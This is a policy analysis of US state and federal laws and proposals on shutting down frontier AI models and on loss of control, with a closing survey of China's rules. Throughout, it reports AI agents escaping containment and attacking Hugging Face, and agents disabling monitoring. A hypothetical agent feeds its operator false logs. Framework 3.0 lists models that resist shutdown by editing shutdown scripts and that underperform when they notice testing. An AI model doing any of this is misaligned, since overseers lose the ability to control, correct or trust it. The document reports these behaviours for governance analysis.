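The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, mainly covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, the developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Under the bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled.

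A developer that had published its model's weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies, because it does not control them. A developer also does not control a copy that a model has made of itself on a stranger's server, although that is arguably when a shutdown is most urgent. The bill partly addressed this by requiring operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's models. But this requirement applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, so neither rule would have applied to a copy on a small rented server.

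SB 1047 did not specify when a developer must use its shutdown capability. It would have required the developer to describe those conditions in a safety protocol and follow the protocol as written. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a concern similar to the "safe state" in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

Other parts of the bill would have put more pressure on developers to stop. A developer could not use or release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

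The ban exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could have argued that it did not cover the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. The duty to have a shutdown capability would have applied during the test if the models exceeded the bill's thresholds.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Governor Newsom's main objection in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which did not mention the shutdown requirement, was that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of their actual risk. Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but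 wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

The point about specialised models has some merit. The complaint about settings is weaker for loss of control, which can happen even during a test, as when OpenAI's agents later escaped from one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024).

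Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed California's SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the objection to selecting models by size was evidently not decisive. The strictness of SB 1047's duties probably mattered more. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the legislature's "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. One provision responds to Newsom's worry about rules that cannot keep up with the technology. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

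### How the three laws describe loss of control

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York and Illinois as following the same core template, so the definitions in the three laws are nearly identical. Two of the three laws mention loss of control.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

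Under this definition, evading control is a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to harm on that scale. A model that copied itself out of a laboratory and then did nothing would not qualify by itself, although a developer might reasonably conclude that the next copy could cause much more harm. The words "or user" extend the definition to an agent that stops obeying the customer who runs it, even if the developer could still switch it off.

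Loss of control also appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, alters or removes a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

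Only the item on deception can apply when nobody has been harmed, and developers need not report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The EU's Code of Practice defines "loss of control", but none of the three laws defines that term or "evading".

The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is the kind of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk describes. But it caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. California could require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also argue that the exclusion for evaluations applied, although its test measured hacking skill and was not meant to elicit deception of OpenAI. The vetoed bill would have fitted the incident better because its list of reportable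 incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

### What developers must do

All three laws apply to frontier models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year together with their affiliates. A large developer must:

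- write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

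The table shows where the laws differ. The details for New York and Illinois come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
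| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing required before operating a model | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
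| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Duty to halt a model | None | None | None |

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which could be at the end of a long investigation. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer gains less by delaying its conclusions.

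A report does not give the state any power to stop the model. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and may pass them to other parts of government, including federal agencies. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027.

Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no penalties for breaching them. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses mention only large developers. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. That test could have covered a well-funded laboratory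 with hardly any sales.

### What legislators removed

A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required each developer to state in its framework whether it could promptly shut down the copies of a model that it controlled. A developer could have answered no, so this provision would not have required anyone to have that ability. But customers, journalists and officials would have learned the answer, and a false answer would have been illegal.

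The enacted text has no such clause. It requires developers to describe in a framework how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but lets them decide whether to mention shutdown. The clause was probably removed by the Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025, which reworked the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

New York gave up more, dropping a ban on deploying any model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the RAISE bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original provisions with a text much closer to California's,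 without the ban. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

A ban on deploying a dangerous model is narrower than a duty to halt one, because the danger may appear after deployment or during internal use. The ban would still have given the state its own standard to enforce. Under the amended act, a developer that concludes its model poses a catastrophic risk may release it anyway, provided that the developer publishes a summary of that conclusion and has not promised in its framework to withhold such a model. The developer might still be liable under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

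### Can a developer's own promises oblige it to stop?

The safety framework is the most plausible indirect source of a duty to halt a model. In it, a large developer must describe how it responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also review whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. The developer must then follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

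A developer's framework might commit it to suspend internal use of any model that can copy itself to an outside server undetected. If tests show that a model can do this and staff continue to use it, the developer has broken the law. The state can then enforce a duty to halt that the developer chose for itself.

Suppose another developer's framework commits senior executives to "review the evidence and take appropriate action". Its model passes the same danger point, and the executives review the evidence and keep the model running. The developer has probably complied. The laws require a framework to cover ten topics, but they do not set a minimum level of safety or list any situation in which the developer must stop. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how they approach it. In any of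 the three states, a lawyer could argue that a framework with no thresholds or incident procedures does not comply. If that argument succeeded, the developer would have to add some content, but not a promise to halt.

So a developer could lawfully promise very little. The penalty clause gives it a reason to, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague commitment than a precise one. SB 1047 would have limited this incentive by judging the protocol against an outside standard. Carrying out the protocol would have had to satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care, and the protocol's requirements would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check.

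A developer can also change its promises, but it must publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company that found its commitment to halt inconvenient could remove it and explain why up to a month later, although relying on the new text before publishing it would be risky. The duty to publish discourages this somewhat, since employees, customers and rivals would notice that a company had dropped a safety commitment just as its models were becoming more dangerous.

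The penalties add limited pressure. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. SB 53 also does not specify whether running a model for a month in breach of a framework counts as one violation or many.

From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a power to stop a model, but the statement is mostly about the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact people, so a developer with a dangerous model can still file it. A developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes. New York's new AI office can make further rules, but the act describes these as rules to implement its provisions and gives only extra reporting and publication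 requirements as examples, so an order to halt would probably exceed that authority.

### Transparency first

The case for these laws is that legislators should collect evidence before they impose stricter rules. According to SB 53's findings, the main developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Requiring companies to publish their frameworks makes the documents easier to compare, and requiring companies to follow them makes it risky to advertise precautions they don't take. Legislators should also learn from incident reports which dangers are real, which is the kind of evidence Newsom wanted in 2024. The legislature accepted in the findings that more legislation may be necessary, for instance if models from smaller companies become dangerous.

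There is also a practical argument against legally requiring a halt. A legislature would have to define the test result or behaviour that should stop a model, and developers have not agreed on one. A badly chosen trigger could stop harmless models or miss dangerous ones, while disclosure is useful whatever the right threshold is.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that the company is ignoring its framework would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower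 provisions.

*California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment with them.

Transparency works best as a first step when failures are small enough to learn from. For loss of control, that depends on developers reporting near misses, but the definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of them. The Hugging Face attack was an unusually informative near miss, and the public learned about it from two companies' own announcements. The findings in the California and New York laws acknowledge the limits of this approach by stating that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but neither law imposes a duty of care.

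### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, addresses the criticism about enforcement more directly by requiring an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the main step beyond the California and New York laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification.

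A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety and access to unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

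An audit should catch a developer that promised to suspend a self-copying model but kept using it. It would do much less about a developer that promised only to take appropriate action, because the auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements and followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The assessment of internal controls might show that nobody in the company has real authority to stop a model, but the auditor can only recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance. The vetoed SB 1047 also included annual audits. Illinois has revived that part of the bill but not its requirement for a shutdown capability.

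The audit may matter well outside Illinois. According to Capitol News Illinois, lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but about 40% of the US AI market, and they think this creates a national standard in practice. Federal opposition to state AI laws could still undo that standard, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

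On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack, using older and broader laws to try to change a frontier developer's behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, and cites a BBC report that it appears to be the first lawsuit by a US state over the incident.

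In his nuisance claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also alleges that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive. The state claims that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what the state regards as OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

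OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the incident.

These claims avoid the main limits of SB 53 because the state does not have to show that the attack killed anyone, did $1 billion of damage or met the definition of a critical safety incident. They could also lead to wider remedies than SB 53, which offers only a civil penalty. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to pay penalties, change its business practices and give up any profits from the conduct. SB 53 allows these claims because its duties add to those under other laws.

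SB 53 could still help in a case like this one. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could probably base part of a claim on a violation of SB 53. The state could also compare a company's published framework with what the company did. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, it would be a critical safety incident under SB 53 even though nobody was hurt.

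If California wins, a court could in principle issue an injunction requiring OpenAI to stop testing certain models until it has better containment. The injunction would rest on law that predates frontier AI, so the outcome is much harder to predict than under a statutory rule. The judge would first have to decide whether developing an AI model can be a public nuisance at all. An injunction would also be slow. The case is at an early stage, and filing it does not oblige OpenAI to switch anything off. An official who needed to stop an out-of-control model that day would need a faster power, which some lawmakers proposed in 2026.

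## Who could order a shutdown under the proposals before US lawmakers?

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would let a government in the United States stop a frontier model even if its developer wanted to keep running it. They differ in which officials would have this power and how much would have to go wrong before those officials could use it.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendations |
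|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Commerce Department | The state |
| What triggers an order? | An incident that has already happened, including loss of control | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage | An emergency |
| What must the developer do beforehand? | Be able to stop the model, cut off users and shut it down | Undergo regular outside evaluations | Have a verified protocol for containing and shutting down its models |
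| Status | In a House committee | A draft that Anthropic is promoting | Awaiting legislation, which the next governor promises in January |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others, if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

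The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, requiring companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. Somewhat oddly, the department's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are not due until 90 days after the mandatory rules.

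The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, would decide whether to order a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary must first determine that one of these incidents has occurred outside structured testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
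- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" arises.

The bill defines that last term as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting monitoring or shutdown mechanisms, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

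The bill's definition does not require any risk, although Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes it as covering a "risky action". A customer service agent that ended conversations quickly instead of solving problems would arguably qualify. The main safeguard is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the department could hardly shut down a whole model because of that agent.

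The federal bill's broad definition has the advantage that it would let the department act against a model that had disabled its monitoring but not yet hurt anyone. Under California's SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it injures or kills someone.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the exclusion for testing stopped applying when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". It would have more difficulty with the requirement that a covered company offer the system to others. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could use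 that power to include internal models.

A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify users as far as practicable. The department then checks compliance, for example through an inspection, and the secretary reports to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not respond within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a company that fixes the problem could still have to wait for the secretary or the court to lift the order.

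Penalties reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations, after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company that defied an order for 25 days could owe $500 million, which equals the annual revenue at which the bill begins to apply to a company.

The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Congressman Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position by then, because House Democrats, who will have the majority, elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. Two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, support the bill, according to Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*.

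### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was lobbying for its own federal bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* summarises the draft. The government could block a model's release only if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from specified dangers, such as the creation or release of a bioweapon. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as this did not affect the evaluator's independence.

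The thresholds match those in SB 53 and, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), those in the Great American AI Act, a draft that House members published in June. That draft would have required audits every six months but, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, gave no federal agency a veto. Anthropic's draft goes further by letting the government block a release.

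The thresholds in Anthropic's draft look much higher than the 10 deaths or $100 million in the Kill Switch Act, but they refer to harm that a model might cause, while the Act's figures refer to harm that has already happened. Officials could therefore use Anthropic's version before anyone had died.

High thresholds are defensible because they reserve a drastic power for potential disasters and make it harder for officials to block a model over a minor fault or a political grudge. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that Congress should act on.

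Somebody has to predict the harm, which can be difficult. An evaluator may be able to show that a model helps novices make a pathogen, but would find it much harder to show that a model's hacking skills could cause $1 billion in damage rather than $200 million. A developer with a product ready to sell would have a strong incentive to dispute the estimate. Tom's Hardware questioned whether the bill would be enough to keep a model under control. A power to block releases would also do little about models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

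The draft could also leave states without the power to order a shutdown, since Tom's Hardware reports that it would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. The draft appears to be the company's version of such a law, since the spokesperson said it contains proposals that Anthropic has advocated since June.

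### California's recommendations

In 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a kill switch provision. A 2025 expert report for the state avoided the idea, according to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*.

Newsom revived the idea of a mandatory "kill switch" for frontier models on 18 September 2026. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked a state agency whether it would be feasible and effective to require one, with an independent organisation repeatedly verifying that it works. He also asked about placing independent auditors inside developers' laboratories and adding more kinds of loss of control to the definition of a critical safety incident.

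The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. Under them, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down if necessary. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

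The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. It could use this power earlier than any of the shutdown powers, because it could restrict how a developer builds its next model before any model had caused harm.

The governor's summary gives the shutdown power to "the state" and does not define an emergency. Lawmakers would have to choose who decides, define in law the conditions for a shutdown, and set the penalties and any right of appeal. They could choose the Office of Emergency Services, which the agency consulted and which already receives incident reports under SB 53.

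Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Independent verification may take longer, because Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations that want to do it.

California's shutdown power could reach many major AI companies, since 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to the order. But the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That wording threatens California's testing and reporting plans more directly than its shutdown power, which is not on the list. Broadband Breakfast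 reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lieu also opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further.

### Who decides, what stops and when?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. The objection applies most clearly to California, which has not yet written a bill. The Kill Switch Act answers all three questions, though not always well.

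One proposal would let a single cabinet secretary order a shutdown. The secretary would have to consult two other officials but would not need their agreement, and Congress and the courts would become involved only after the order. An administration could threaten a shutdown to pressure a company it disliked. Requiring a judge's approval first would reduce that danger but take time, which might be scarce in an emergency.

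The two federal proposals also rely on different expertise. The Commerce Department probably knows more about what the models can do, because it already has a centre that tests models from developers who volunteer. Homeland Security has more experience responding to cyberattacks.

Depending on how the secretary uses the power, an order could stop one customer's agent or an entire model that thousands of businesses have built into their products. If a hospital used the model to schedule operations, a sudden shutdown could harm patients. The bill directs the department to consider gradual measures, backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but it does not require a company to warn the hospital before switching the model off.

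Timing is the hardest of the three. Industry safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The Kill Switch Act would require an incident to have already occurred, so no one would have to judge how likely a disaster is. But a company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked within three days. The department could investigate on its own initiative, but it would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

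### Could anyone carry out the order?

The Brown University paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if US officials tried to stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity. It treats this as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Step | Who acts? | Why might it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
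| 2. Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force other companies to cut the network connection | Internet and data centre companies | They miss one of the connections |
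| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the system uses computers abroad |

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, officials may not be able to find the computers running the AI agent, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and could be done at any of many smaller, less visible sites. Backup power could keep the computers on, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also point to legal and institutional uncertainties. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that if companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts.

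Their conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They accept that officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a much graver emergency, and that cutting the power would probably not work against an agent that could move to other computers faster than officials could find it and issue an order.

In the paper's example, a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the company false logs, so the company notices nothing. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or the computers it runs on.

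The Kill Switch Act would be of limited help here. The mid-sized company probably does not earn $500 million from the system, so the secretary could not send it an order. The developer may earn enough, but ordering it to shut down its own copies would not stop the company's copy. To cover smaller companies, the secretary would have to change the definitions in the annual update before the incident.

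Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The criticism is a little unfair to the Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to prepare for a shutdown and lets the department inspect their preparations. But those provisions cover a company's control over its own systems, roughly the first three steps, and give the department no new power over an independent data centre or an electricity company.

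Even those early steps depend on how well each company has prepared. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover safety in general, not specifically the ability to shut down models, but they suggest that officials should not assume companies are well prepared. A shutdown would also be harder to enforce against foreign companies such as DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is French. The Kill Switch Act would let the department investigate abroad where the law allows, but switching off a foreign data centre would normally require help from the host country's government.

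## Which other countries address loss of control in law?

If a frontier model escaped its developer's control while running on computers in another country, US officials would depend on that country's law to stop it. A common claim is that few jurisdictions outside the EU have any law on the subject. Whether that is true depends on what counts as addressing loss of control, so it helps to sort countries by four tests:

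- Binding and named: an enforceable rule mentions loss of control, or describes it in other words.
- Binding and possibly broad enough: an enforceable duty applies to the most capable models because of their capabilities or training compute, and its wording could include loss of control.
- Official but not binding: a government or its standards body treats loss of control as a danger in a published text, but nobody faces a penalty for ignoring it.
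- Nothing specific: the country's AI law, if it has one, contains only general principles or duties for particular uses.

A duty to have people oversee high-risk systems, like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passes neither binding test because it depends on how a system is used, not on its capabilities.

The strictest test is whether an enforceable rule names loss of control, and the EU does not pass it. Article 55 of the AI Act is enforceable but does not mention loss of control, and the recital and the Code of Practice that do mention it are not binding. South Korea does not pass either, because Article 32 of its AI law requires companies to manage the risks of systems above a compute threshold without naming loss of control. California's SB 53 passes because its reporting duties cover loss of control that injures or kills someone, but it is a state law, and no national law discussed here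 passes.

### China's binding law

China is the hardest country to classify, because its authorities have published a great deal about loss of control but put very little of it into binding law.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, supplying data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, notes that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for developers. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also finds no detailed duties in the article, but argues that it gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

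According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), the amendment also raised the fines for violating cybersecurity obligations and extended the law's reach abroad. These changes could affect a developer whose agents broke into a Chinese company's network. But neither the general cybersecurity duty nor Article 20 requires keeping a model under control.

China's newest binding measures cover AI services that imitate human companions, and have applied since 15 July 2026. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created companions from Doubao and Qwen before the deadline. According to a University of Cologne blog post, a security assessment is mandatory when a provider launches such a service, makes major technical changes, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Providers must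 also give users an easy way to leave, and may not prolong a conversation to stop them from leaving.

A user can therefore end a conversation, but the system continues to run for everyone else. Whether a service needs an assessment depends partly on how popular it is, not on how capable its model is. A much more powerful model used only in its developer's laboratory would not need an assessment under these measures.

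China's earlier measures on recommendation algorithms and generative AI mainly concern content. None of China's binding rules appears to mention loss of control or to set duties specifically for frontier models.

### Three versions of a safety framework

Chinese guidance is much more explicit. The main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national cybersecurity standards committee writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and has published a new version every September since 2024.

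The 2024 version treated loss of control as a distant possibility. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), that version did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version (2.0) added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

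China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this change a "major leap" in governance logic because the core aim had become keeping the technology under human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also finds growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, but describes the document as a roadmap for future standards rather than a binding regulation.

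The committee released the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Where the 2024 version speculated about future AI, the National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour that the industry has already reported:

- some models refused a user's instruction to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue a task;
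- some models noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done;
- models trying to improve their test scores escaped an isolated environment and broke into real systems outside it.

The last item closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, although the passage doesn't name a company. The framework warns that such behaviour makes it harder to control, interrupt and reliably test models.

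Version 3.0 also grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, its scale of use, and where people use it. Unlike the EU's list of high-risk uses, this approach could cover a powerful model that is still in testing.

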